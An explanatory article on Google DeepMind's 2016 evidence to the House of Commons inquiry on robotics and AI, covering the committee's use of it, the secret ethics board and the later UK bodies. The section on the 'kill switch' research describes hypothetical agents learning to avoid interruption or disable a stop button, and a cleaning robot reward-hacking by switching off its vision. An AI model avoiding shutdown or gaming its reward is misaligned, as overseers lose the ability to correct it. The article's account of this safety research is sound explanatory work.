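# Google DeepMind's 2016 Evidence to the House of Commons Inquiry on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence

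## What was the 2016 inquiry, and why did DeepMind's evidence matter to it?

In March 2016 the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence (AI). Google DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sent written evidence that spring, numbered ROB0062 in Parliament's evidence system. The submission is an early example of a leading AI developer giving a legislature its views on jobs, ethics and the control of its own technology. The committee cited it in several places in its report, published on 12 October 2016.

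### Select committees and written evidence

A select committee is a group of members of Parliament (MPs) from different parties who examine one area of public business. Each government department has one in the Commons, with up to 11 members, and according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees* the committee examines the department's spending, policies and administration. The Science and Technology Committee examined the Government Office for Science and associated public bodies. When its AI report came out, it had ten members: five Conservatives, four from Labour and one from the Scottish National Party.

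Such a committee does most of its work through inquiries. It picks a topic, publishes a list of questions with a deadline, reads the replies (the written evidence), questions some people in person, and writes a report. Anyone may submit written evidence, according to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), and nobody has to answer every question. Committees publish most of what they receive and may quote it. Deliberately misleading a committee can amount to contempt of the House, which gives a company some reason to be careful about its facts. But a claim in a written submission goes unchallenged unless the MPs call its author to a hearing or check it some other way.

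A select committee can make recommendations, and the Government should respond within two months, but the committee cannot make law and "can't require anyone to act". DeepMind's evidence could therefore shape a recommendation, which ministers were free to reject, but it could not lead directly to a rule binding the company.

### Why the committee took up AI

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee started the inquiry after the Government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its policy on AI. The committee had asked for the statement as part of its "evidence check" work. Its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), gives this failure as the reason for the inquiry. Energy Voice, covering a report on smart meters from the same exercise, mentioned late replies and two areas in which ministers could not supply statements at all. AI was presumably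 one of the two.

In its submission to the inquiry, the Government mostly named the experts and institutions discussing AI's wider effects, and the committee remarked that the Government itself was missing from the list. When pressed further, the Government accepted that it had a role in managing risks. The committee could not learn much from ministers about what AI systems could do or what their makers were doing about safety, so it had to rely on evidence from universities, campaign groups and companies.

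The MPs also worried about timing. They wrote that policymakers tend to examine a new technology too late to have much influence on it, and they hoped to be "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant". During the inquiry, the White House was running workshops on AI, and the Queen's Speech, which sets out the Government's legislative programme, promised a bill on driverless vehicles.

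UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* gives the opening date as 22 March 2016, a week after newspapers reported that a DeepMind program had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go 4–1. Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, began her launch statement with robots "beating humans at even the most complex games, like Go", as quoted in Tech City News' *UK government launches AI and robotics inquiry* (2016). Despite that headline, the inquiry was Parliament's, and the Government was one of its subjects. On 27 April, Donnelly (2016), writing to Blackwood for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, attributed the recent attention to AI partly to DeepMind's program. The committee did not give the match as its reason for acting, but these statements strongly suggest that the match helped make AI a subject on which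 MPs expected the public to listen.

The call for evidence asked about four matters:

- what robotics and AI would do to jobs in the UK, and whether the Government was preparing people with the right skills and training;
- how far the country was turning these technologies to social and economic benefit;
- whether its arrangements for funding, research and innovation would keep it at the forefront, and what more the Government should do;
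- which social, legal and ethical issues the technologies raised, and how to deal with them.

The committee acknowledged that robotics and AI are different. Most robots of the time followed fixed instructions and used no AI, while much AI was software that was not part of a robot. The committee studied them together because it expected robots increasingly to run on learning software. DeepMind was interested in the software side.

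### DeepMind in early 2016

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, according to *The DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*, a page from Hassabis's old college, Queens' College, Cambridge. Some press reports give the year as 2011. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million and kept it in London, where it had offices in King's Cross by 2016. The committee described DeepMind as one of the largest machine learning laboratories in the world.

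DeepMind's aim was broader than any product. In *DeepMind's work in 2016*, Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017) described a long-term mission to build general-purpose learning systems, meaning programs that could work out an unfamiliar problem from scratch. They also wrote that they were still a long way from anything most people would call intelligence. AI in 2016 was what the field calls narrow, because each program did one kind of task and was useless at others.

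Most of the progress behind DeepMind's reputation came from machine learning. In machine learning, a person writes a procedure for finding a rule, instead of writing the rule itself as in ordinary programming, and the computer runs that procedure over a large set of examples called the training data. To make a spam filter, for example, engineers supply many emails already labelled as spam or not spam. The procedure adjusts the filter's internal numbers a little at a time until its classifications mostly match the labels. If the training has gone well, the filter will also sort unlabelled emails correctly. "Deep learning" is machine learning in which those numbers belong to an artificial neural network with many layers of simple calculating units.

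DeepMind made its name with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system takes an action, observes the result and receives a score, called the reward. Over many attempts, the system shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward in the long run. DeepMind had used this method to build a program that learned classic Atari video games by playing them and became better than human players at a number of them. The designers do not have to supply correct answers or know the best action in advance, as long as they can score the outcome. However, the system finds its own way of getting the reward they choose, which may not be one they had in mind.

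AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined both kinds of learning. DeepMind trained it first on records of games between strong human players and then had it play against versions of itself, with winning as the reward. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. The board is larger than a chessboard and there are usually far more moves to consider, so a computer cannot get far by checking every possible continuation. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional whom both DeepMind and the committee called the world champion, by four games to one. According to Hassabis and colleagues, many experts had thought such a result was a decade away.

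In one of the games it won, AlphaGo played a move so unusual that commentators assumed the program had malfunctioned. The program had no way to explain the move, and people who studied the game afterwards could not fully reconstruct a reason, because no programmer had written a rule that produced it. The committee used the move to introduce the problem of AI decisions that nobody can explain. It observed that this problem hardly matters in a board game but matters a good deal when a patient wants to know why an algorithm has chosen a treatment.

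By then DeepMind was also working with hospitals. It was developing an app to help clinicians spot acute kidney injury, which did not use AI, and starting machine learning research on eye disease with the National Health Service (NHS). On 29 April 2016, the committee's deadline for evidence, *New Scientist* ran a story on how much NHS patient data the company could access, and other papers followed within days. So when the MPs received DeepMind's views on ethics, the company was in the news for its own conduct as well as for Go.

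### What DeepMind could tell the committee

All four of the committee's questions applied directly to DeepMind. It was building the sort of system that might replace some jobs, and it was the obvious case for testing whether Britain was benefiting from British AI. The committee used DeepMind as an example of how AI companies were founded in the UK and then bought by the largest technology firms. Its other examples were SwiftKey, a maker of predictive keyboards bought by Microsoft, and Magic Pony, an image-analysis company bought by Twitter. Whether this pattern is a success or a loss depends on how much of the work and profit stays in the country, and DeepMind at least had stayed in London.

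The question about research funding was awkward for DeepMind. Stephen Muggleton, a professor who appeared for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told the MPs that "companies like DeepMind" were "hoovering up quality people". The committee also cited an editorial in *Nature*, which had warned that researchers' moves to AI companies could leave universities short of people to train the next generation. DeepMind could speak with authority about what AI researchers needed, but it was also one of the main employers competing for them, and any public money for training would help to increase the number of people it could hire.

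DeepMind's evidence on ethics mattered because the company had an internal ethics board and, unlike most other contributors, inside knowledge of the most advanced learning systems of the time. The committee received 67 submissions from universities, engineering bodies, consultants, campaign groups, government bodies, companies, private individuals and a group of 61 primary school children. Microsoft was the only other technology company of comparable reach to contribute. Several academics and institutes could discuss the long-term safety of AI at least as well as DeepMind, but they could not describe what a leading developer intended to do about it.

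The submission was, however, one of 67, and it came from a company with an interest in how Parliament saw its industry. The MPs never examined it in public. They heard 12 witnesses over two days, six on each, and none came from DeepMind. On 24 May they heard from Muggleton, three other witnesses from research and research funding, a campaigner on autonomous weapons, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks. Cotton-Barratt told them that people did not really know how DeepMind's AlphaGo had been better than the best human player. On 28 June they heard from specialists in education, employment and innovation, and then from Microsoft and the robot maker ABB. Three members visited DeepMind on 6 June and questioned Hassabis and others, but the public record of that conversation is a summary written by the committee. ROB0062 is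 therefore the only part of the inquiry's record in which DeepMind gives its views at length in its own words.

### From the deadline to publication

The exact dates on which DeepMind submitted its evidence and Parliament published it are not known. The committee listed the document, ROB0062, without a date. The best indication is Business Insider's *Google DeepMind has urged the UK government to consider funding AI degrees* (2016), an article of 22 June that quoted the document and dated its submission to "last month", meaning May. That would be after the deadline of 29 April, but Bournemouth University's *Committee inquiries open calls for evidence* (2016), a notice to its academics dated 13 May, listed the inquiry as still accepting submissions. Contributors are not supposed to publish their evidence before the committee does, so the document was probably public by the time Business Insider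 quoted it. If DeepMind submitted it in May, that was two months after the Lee Sedol match, and quite possibly after the first stories about patient data had appeared.

Blackwood launched the inquiry, chaired both hearings and joined the visit to DeepMind, but stopped being chair on 19 July, before the inquiry finished. Tania Mathias, another Conservative, took over as interim chair and presented the draft report on 13 September. The five members present agreed to all 99 paragraphs, and the minutes record no vote against any of them.

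The committee published its report on 12 October. In its press notice, which appeared as Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the committee complained that the Government had no strategy for the skills people would need or for the social and ethical questions. This was close to the complaint that had started the inquiry. Mathias added that AI machines still had "narrow and specific roles", and gave playing Go as an example. The Government replied on 16 January 2017, about five weeks after the usual two-month deadline.

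## What did DeepMind tell the committee?

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited DeepMind's evidence in seven footnotes of its report. Five accompany direct quotations totalling fewer than 80 words, and the other two accompany only the committee's description of what DeepMind wrote. This account of the submission is based on those passages, from paragraphs 1.4, 1.5, 2.2 to 2.6, 5.1 and 5.3, and on one press headline.

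DeepMind's submission seems to have introduced the company's work and then addressed the committee's four questions in order, since section 2 deals with jobs and skills (the first question) and section 5 with ethics (the last). Sections 3 and 4 would then be about economic benefits and research funding, but the committee cited nothing from either.

### AlphaGo

In paragraph 1.4, DeepMind wrote that Go was "widely viewed as an unsolved 'grand challenge' for artificial intelligence". A grand challenge is a hard problem that a research field adopts as a public target, so DeepMind was telling the MPs that AlphaGo had reached a target set by other people, though it did not name them in the words quoted. Anyone could check the claim against what AI researchers had predicted about Go before 2016, but it concerns past opinion and does not commit the company to anything.

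Paragraph 1.5 is more useful to a legislator. DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo could not "for the moment do anything besides play Go". This is a specific, easily checked statement, and a modest one for a company to volunteer about its most famous program. But it is true only of the trained program. DeepMind had also already used reinforcement learning on Atari games, and the three MPs who visited the company in June watched a video of an agent learning to play them.

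The qualification "for the moment" matters because DeepMind was aiming for general-purpose AI. An MP who concluded from paragraph 1.5 that AI programs were narrow would have been right in 2016, but would not have known how long that would remain true.

### Jobs and skills

DeepMind wrote in paragraph 2.2 that wider use of AI would make possible "new areas of economic activity and employment". According to the committee's paraphrase, DeepMind also expected certain types of work and skills to become less relevant.

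This is hard to disagree with, partly because it is so loose. DeepMind said that AI will make new employment possible, but not how much, or whether it will go to the people whose work has lost its value. A skill can also become less relevant without anyone losing a job, as when a translator moves from writing first drafts to correcting a machine's. The quoted words include no figure, industry or date. The committee also had material that was much easier to test against later events. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, at the University of Oxford, had estimated that 35% of UK jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years, though they considered only what was technically feasible and left out cost and public resistance.

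DeepMind wrote that one of the "most important steps" was to make sure that present and future workers were "sufficiently skilled and well-versed in digital skills and technologies, particularly STEM subjects" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The sentence doesn't make clear who is responsible for this, because the "we" who would take the step could be the Government, employers, schools or the country at large. DeepMind did not promise in it to train anyone.

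Some witnesses thought the emphasis on STEM was too narrow. Dave Coplin of Microsoft accepted that these subjects were important but told the MPs that discussing only them held the country back, because scientists also needed creativity to succeed. Rose Luckin, a professor at the UCL Institute of Education, said that schools concentrated on routine cognitive skills, which were the easiest to automate. If she was right, extra mathematics lessons that mostly taught routine procedures might protect few people from automation. DeepMind's "particularly" does not exclude other subjects, so the disagreement may have been one of emphasis.

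The committee cited paragraphs 2.2 to 2.6 of DeepMind's evidence together, without quoting them, among submissions that treated better digital skills as essential to limiting the harm AI might do to employment. The committee called the shortage of these skills a "crisis", but DeepMind may not have used that word. Business Insider reported in a headline on 22 June 2016 that the company had urged the Government to consider funding AI degrees, which is the most concrete request known from the submission.

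### The ethics board and autonomous weapons

Paragraph 5.1 is the committee's source for DeepMind's ethics board. The committee mentioned the board briefly, as an example of the ethical frameworks that companies were developing, and quoted nothing. The committee did not name the board's members, describe its powers or rules, or make clear whether it was already meeting.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, published in June 2015, DeepMind had made an ethics and safety board a condition of its sale to Google. More than a year after the sale, Google was still refusing to give details. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who ran DeepMind's applied work, would not tell the newspaper who was on the board, how Google chose them or what they could do. "We will make it public in due course," he said. Asked why the membership was secret, Suleyman said he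 completely agreed with the point and had made it himself to Larry Page, Google's co-founder.

Google had run an advisory body openly before. As The Wall Street Journal pointed out, it named the members of its advisory council on the European "right to be forgotten" and let the public into the council's meetings. Google chose to be secretive about the AI board, and that makes paragraph 5.1 much weaker evidence, because outsiders cannot tell whether a board restrains a company unless they know at least who sits on it and whether it can stop a project.

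In paragraph 5.3 DeepMind raised the part that AI might one day play in lethal autonomous weapons, and what this could mean for "global stability and conflict reduction". The committee defined these weapons as systems that, once given an objective, can assess a situation and decide how to respond without human control.

In the words the committee quoted, DeepMind did not take a side in the dispute over autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 wanted a human to specify every target. The Government had said at a United Nations meeting in November 2015 that it was not convinced of the value of new guidelines or legislation, because existing humanitarian law was the right framework. DeepMind's phrase "conflict reduction" is ambiguous, since it could refer to efforts that autonomous weapons would undermine or to a benefit that AI might bring. DeepMind raised the subject with the committee,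 which has some value coming from a leading developer, but it made no commitment that it could later be accused of breaking.

The Wall Street Journal reported that another condition of the sale barred Google from using DeepMind's AI work for military or intelligence purposes. This reported commitment is far more definite than anything quoted from paragraph 5.3, and the committee's report does not mention it.

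### What the founders said elsewhere

DeepMind's three founders also discussed ethics and risk outside the submission, in a short essay for the website Edge, which had asked contributors what they thought about machines that think. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had argued for years that AI was making rapid progress, and that everyone should think very seriously about its safety and ethics.

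Suleyman was more dismissive of worries about existential risk, meaning the danger of human extinction or permanent ruin, when he spoke at a machine learning event in London that June. The date was probably Friday 5 June, because Consumerist's *Google* (2015), a mocking response to the Journal's article, appeared the following Monday. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had all voiced concern about AI's potential to harm humanity. Suleyman said of existential risk that "it's become a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". According to Business Insider's *Google*, he spent several minutes on slides of impending natural disasters, which he thought people should worry about instead.

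The Journal reported in its opening sentence that Google's researchers called anyone who talked about AI destroying humanity "preposterous". But in the quotation it printed, Suleyman applied that word to discussing consciousness and robot rights. He complained that existential risk had crowded out other subjects, which is compatible with the Edge essay as long as "safety" means the safety of systems that exist or soon will.

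Suleyman also gave a reason not to fear AI, though it is weaker than his complaint. He said AI would be "a hugely powerful tool that we control and that we direct", with limits on its capabilities, like a washing machine or a tractor. But a reinforcement learning system doesn't follow steps chosen by an engineer, as a washing machine does. Keeping control of it is a technical problem, and DeepMind was treating it as one a year later. The committee noted press reports from June 2016 that the company was working with Oxford academics on a way for people to interrupt a learning system without it learning to avoid being interrupted. Such research is relevant to both near-term and distant dangers, so the two are harder to separate than Suleyman suggested.

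The passages the committee cited from the submission fit his priorities fairly well. They deal with jobs, skills, company ethics and weapons, and none concerns AI escaping human control. But DeepMind may have written about long-term risk in a paragraph the committee did not cite.

Safety came up when Suleyman and Demis Hassabis met the three MPs on 6 June 2016. The committee's summary, which does not separate the two men's remarks, records that ethics and safety "must be paramount" and that DeepMind was discussing standards and best practices with other AI companies. It also mentions "safe exploration" as a way to keep AI within defined constraints. A reinforcement learning system has to try unfamiliar actions to find out which ones work, and outside a game some of those actions could injure someone or break something. Safe exploration means letting the system learn without causing such harm,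 for example by having it practise in a simulation first. The summary gives no method or deadline, but it has more technical detail about safety than any of the passages cited from the submission.

On 10 October 2016, two days before the committee published its report, Suleyman went further than the submission had on jobs, saying he had seen no evidence of AI affecting the workforce. Fortune (2016) reported his view that AI was still decades away from replacing people at work on a large scale, though he thought the subject deserved attention. The passage the committee quoted from paragraph 2.2 of DeepMind's submission gave no date for the change. The two statements do not conflict, but Suleyman's timescale makes training look less urgent as a defence against unemployment.

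## How did the committee use DeepMind's evidence?

Seven of the 212 footnotes in the committee's report cite DeepMind's submission. The same number cite the trade body techUK, and 14 cite Innovate UK, the Government's innovation agency.

| Footnote | Report paragraph | Submission paragraph | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.4 | Quotation on Go as a hard problem for AI |
| 8 | 4 | 1.5 | Quotation on AlphaGo's narrowness |
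| 27 | 16 | 2.2 | Quotation and paraphrase on new and declining kinds of work |
| 54 | 28 | 2.2–2.6 | Citation, with three other submissions, on digital skills |
| 56 | 29 | 2.2 | Quotation on digital skills and STEM subjects |
| 114 | 56 | 5.3 | Quotation on autonomous weapons |
| 137 | 64 | 5.1 | Citation for the existence of the ethics board |

Two of the footnotes concern AlphaGo, three concern jobs and skills, one concerns weapons, and one concerns the ethics board. In the AlphaGo passages, the committee worked DeepMind's words into its own sentences and named DeepMind only in the notes. A reader who skipped the notes would not know that the description of Go as a "grand challenge" came from DeepMind, which had just won at the game.

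The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee named DeepMind in the text on jobs and weapons, but mainly to introduce subjects that others then argued about. After DeepMind's sentence on new employment, the committee cited the Global Priorities Project and Deloitte for optimism about jobs, and Innovate UK and the Oxford estimates for doubt. The weapons passage is similar, with the argument coming from the campaign group Article 36.

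### What the committee learned about DeepMind from others

The committee did not cite the submission in its passages on verification (checking that a system does what its designers intended), transparency, bias or privacy. It discussed DeepMind in three of those passages, but used other sources.

The committee drew its account of AlphaGo's unexplained move from the Global Priorities Project's written evidence and from witnesses at the May hearing. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Stephen Muggleton complained that when the top Go player lost, only the human could explain what had happened. He wanted more work on systems that communicate with people, which neural networks had no built-in ability to do. The committee relied on press reports about DeepMind and NHS patient data for the privacy passage, and on a BBC story for the verification passage.

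DeepMind may have written about some of these subjects. Paragraph 5.2, for instance, lies between the two paragraphs that the committee cited from the ethics section, and its content is unknown. But the committee could also quote Dave Coplin of Microsoft, and it did so on transparency, bias, privacy and accountability. Those quotations all come from his answers at the June hearing, and the committee had no such transcript for DeepMind.

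### The visit of 6 June 2016

Nicola Blackwood, Victoria Borwick and Matt Warman toured DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, heard a presentation from Mustafa Suleyman, and then questioned him and Demis Hassabis. The committee printed a summary of the visit as an annex to its report.

Much of the summary is about games, including a comparison of two chess computers. IBM's Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Pocket Fritz played at a higher standard when it won a tournament in Argentina in 2009, but it searched fewer than 20,000 moves a second. The comparison suggests that a program can improve by choosing better what to examine, which helps readers understand AlphaGo.

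The summary also describes AlphaGo's unusual moves as a source of new knowledge for human players. Lee Sedol had reportedly won every game since the match and said that AlphaGo had taught him to be more creative. In the body of its report, the committee treated the same moves as a transparency problem. Both views can be right, since a Go player can learn from a move without knowing why the program chose it.

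The annex's section on health describes the kidney app and DeepMind's wish to learn what tools doctors and nurses needed. It does not mention patient data, although the first press story on the subject had appeared more than five weeks earlier. The founders' remarks on ethics and safety take up two short items at the end. The committee mentioned the annex once in the body of its report, to record that the visit had happened, and did not cite it in support of any finding.

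### The research behind the "kill switch"

Michael Osborne, the Oxford researcher who had co-written the estimates of jobs at risk, told the MPs that the field had put performance ahead of understanding its algorithms. He said verification had suffered, but he thought the field was now making progress. The committee gave two examples in paragraph 42, both from June 2016. One was DeepMind's work with Oxford academics on what the BBC had called a "kill switch".

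The work was already public when the MPs visited. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, announced it in a post, *New paper* (2016), on 1 June, a week before the BBC story. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) also publicised it as a joint effort with DeepMind. The annex does not mention the work, so either the subject did not come up or the committee left it out of the summary.

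Laurent Orseau, who worked at DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, who worked at both institutes, wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The paper addresses the problem that a reinforcement learning system, though its power is easy to cut, may learn the wrong thing from being stopped.

Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside, because the outside work matters more. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, which earns the robot nothing. Working outside is therefore worth at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, which nobody wanted. The person was dealing with the rain, but the robot's learning procedure treated the interruptions as part of the job. In the same way, a robot that could disable its stop button might learn to do so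 if that brought in more reward.

In their remedy, Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption as the temporary replacement of a system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with one that a person has picked, such as "stop moving". They call a system safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as well as it would if it expected never to be interrupted again. It should neither avoid nor seek interruptions.

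Whether a system has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), for how much reward will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move the old estimate part of the way towards a target. If r is the reward just received, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and s′ is the new situation, the targets are:

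- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′ available in s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the system actually takes next

If a person interrupts in the new situation and forces a poor action, that action doesn't affect Q-learning's target, which uses the best action available. Sarsa's target uses the forced action, so the algorithm assigns a lower value to every choice that tends to lead to an interruption.

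Orseau and Armstrong proved that this can permanently change what Sarsa does. In their example, a system can receive a reward of 0.9 at every step, or take a route that gives a reward of 1 at every step but passes through a place where a person may interrupt and reduce that step's reward to 0. With a discount of 0.5, the first option is worth 1.8 (0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on), and the second is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions occur at least half the time, the second option is worth no more than 1.75, and Sarsa learns to take the first. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by updating its estimate, when a person interrupts, with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

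The proofs behind the guarantee require the stop button to fail sometimes, though less and less often, because a system that is always stopped in some situation can never learn what would have happened there. For an idealised agent that can learn any non-random environment a computer could simulate, Orseau and Armstrong let the button work with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t, which is only about 93% after a million steps. They left open whether the probability could rise faster. They also assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward, and they did not know whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, could easily be made safe in the same way.

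The committee's short description of the aim was accurate, but it called the kill switch "code", whereas the paper consists of definitions and proofs and reports no experiment. MIRI classed the work under corrigibility, the study of systems that do not resist correction by people. That fits better than verification, which is meant to establish that a system behaves as intended, because safe interruptibility is useful when a system doesn't.

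### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The committee's other example of progress was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper written outside DeepMind. Three of its six authors were at Google Brain, then a separate AI group within Google, and the other three were at OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. The committee correctly wrote "Google", as did *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), Google's announcement of the paper. But the committee's sentence comes straight after the one about Google DeepMind, so a quick reader could easily credit DeepMind with both examples.

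Amodei and colleagues wanted to move discussion of AI accidents away from speculation about superintelligence and towards problems that researchers could test. They illustrated five with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (side effects).
- It might switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It might have to act on limited information because its owners cannot check every decision (scalable oversight).
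- It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It might use in an office the harsh methods it learned in a factory (distributional shift).

The committee also used this paper to explain "safe exploration" in the annex. It dated the paper to 21 June, 15 days after the visit, so it must have added the reference later. According to the paper, safe exploration already had a sizeable literature, and simple cases had a workable solution. Engineers could, for example, program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground. That works if the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which they probably cannot do for a system running a power grid. Other proposals included confining the system to situations from which it could recover, or having a person approve risky actions, though there might be too many to check. Amodei and colleagues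 noted that researchers had not yet tried using deep neural networks with one family of methods, those that penalise rare disasters. DeepMind's systems used deep networks, so the founders' remark about safe exploration is better understood as describing a research aim than a safeguard already in place.

### The proposed Commission on Artificial Intelligence

None of this research appears in the recommendations of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The committee concluded that it was too soon to regulate the whole sector, but that scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions should begin at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would set out principles for developing and using AI, and advise the Government on any regulation needed. Its members would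 come from law, philosophy, the sciences, industry, campaign groups and the public.

The case against early regulation came mostly from techUK and from Rob Buckingham, a robotics specialist who warned about too much red tape at the wrong time. At the hearing on 24 May, Nick Jennings, who appeared for the Royal Society's machine learning group, gave a better argument, one that will still apply when the field is no longer young. He thought regulation should apply to uses of AI and not to its basic principles, because the same techniques can run a driverless car or recognise speech on a phone, and the risks are very different.

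The idea of a commission came from several sources. Geoff Mulgan, chief executive of the innovation charity Nesta, had proposed one in a talk at the Turing Institute in February 2016, before the inquiry opened. Nesta's *Machine intelligence commission UK*, which grew out of the talk, calls for institutions able to "interrogate, inspect and influence technological development". Mulgan thought the public would not trust the technology without such institutions, and said distrust had held up progress with genetically modified crops and personal health data.

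In a related proposal to the committee, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute jointly called for a "Warnock-style" commission, named after Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. The campaign group Future Advocacy also called for one.

The committee proposed a permanent commission, like the body on environmental pollution that Nesta took as a model, but did not ask for the powers that Nesta wanted. The commission could examine and advise, and the recommendation would not have let it inspect a company's systems or require DeepMind to name the members of its ethics board.

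### The Government's reply and the bodies it created

In a letter of 21 October 2016, the Turing Institute welcomed the committee's report and offered to take a leading role, according to Tech Monitor, but the decision belonged to ministers. In a letter of 30 November about a separate report on robotics and AI, Prime Minister Theresa May described the committee's report as a case for more coordination through a government strategy and mentioned its emphasis on STEM skills (10 Downing Street, 2016).

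The Government published its formal reply on 16 January 2017. The next day, the leaders of the Royal Society and British Academy's joint data governance project welcomed a "signal" that ministers would draw on expert advice about principles and regulation (Royal Society, 2017). This was much less than an agreement to set up a commission, and no commission was later set up at the Turing Institute.

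The Government divided the work. Its November 2017 Budget announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which would work with regulators and industry. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) attributed the decision partly to a recommendation from the Royal Society and British Academy project. The Foundation had supported that recommendation, so it was not a neutral judge. A month before the Budget, an independent review of AI published by the Government had recommended making the Turing Institute the national institute for AI as well as data science. This concerned the institute's research, not the oversight role the committee had in mind.

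By June 2018 ministers were relying on three bodies, which WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) lists as the Centre, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and an AI Council. In November 2018 a minister told the House of Lords that the Government had announced the Council's chair but had not yet set up the Council, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018).

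The Turing Institute became a founding partner of an ethics body, the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to DCMS on Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) describes this body as independent, with £5 million from the foundation over five years. Like the body the committee proposed, it had an interest in public deliberation, but it was a charity's initiative and had no official duty to advise ministers on regulation.

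### Did DeepMind change any recommendation?

The committee is not known to have adopted any proposal that DeepMind made and few others did, which would be the best evidence of influence. It did not recommend public funding for AI degrees, the most concrete request attributed to the submission, nor did it make any recommendation on autonomous weapons.

On digital skills, DeepMind was supporting a position that the MPs already held. Three of the seven footnotes concern jobs and skills, and the committee demanded that the Government publish its overdue Digital Strategy. But the committee had already made that demand in three earlier reports, and the strategy had been due in January 2016, before the inquiry opened.

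The ethics board is more likely to have influenced the committee. The committee listed it alongside an engineering institute's project and work in the European Parliament, and noted that nobody seemed to be sharing lessons between such efforts, which was part of its case for a commission. But the board was only one example of the problem, and the committee's argument would have been nearly as strong without it. DeepMind is not known to have asked for a commission.

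Evidence from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute is much easier to trace in the committee's report than DeepMind's. He recommended involving AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry and ministries in deciding how to govern AI. The committee quoted him and then proposed a commission with a similarly broad membership. His institute was among those that had asked for a commission.

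DeepMind's words may have had more effect on how people described AI and the report. Its admission that AlphaGo could only play Go supported the committee's picture of AI as narrow, which the interim chair repeated to the press. However, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden had made the same point in a lecture the committee also cited. The emphasis on STEM that Downing Street noticed comes from the evidence the committee quoted, chiefly from DeepMind and Buckingham, and does not appear in the formal recommendations.

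The visit could have influenced the report without being cited in a footnote. Borwick and Warman, who had both met the founders, were two of the five members who approved the report in September. The published minutes do not record what the members said.

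## What became of the matters DeepMind raised?

### The ethics board

The ethics board that DeepMind mentioned in paragraph 5.1 was almost entirely secret in 2016 and remained so. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, neither company announced the board. According to the Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017), the public only heard of it through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Within two weeks, the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on one.

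The most specific answer came in 2019, when The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" at the time of the sale. Under this agreement, the board would control any artificial general intelligence (a system roughly as capable as a person across most intellectual work) that DeepMind built. If the report is right, the board had great formal power, but over a kind of system that did not yet exist.

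DeepMind's senior staff cited the board as evidence that the company was trying to "lead the way" on ethics. The Guardian asked about the board for three years and got one answer on the record, and DeepMind would not confirm that the board had officially met. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) reported that the board convened in early 2016, which would be shortly before DeepMind wrote to the committee. The membership list that Mustafa Suleyman had promised in 2015 never appeared, and an MP could check nothing about the board except that the company claimed to have one.

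### Attempts at independence

On 3 October 2017 DeepMind launched a research unit called Ethics & Society. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) argued that technology is not neutral and that the people who make it are responsible for its social effects. DeepMind named six outside fellows to advise the unit, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Diane Coyle. The unit was much more open than DeepMind's ethics board, which Silicon Republic noted was a separate body. But the unit's job was research, and DeepMind did not say it had the power to stop a project.

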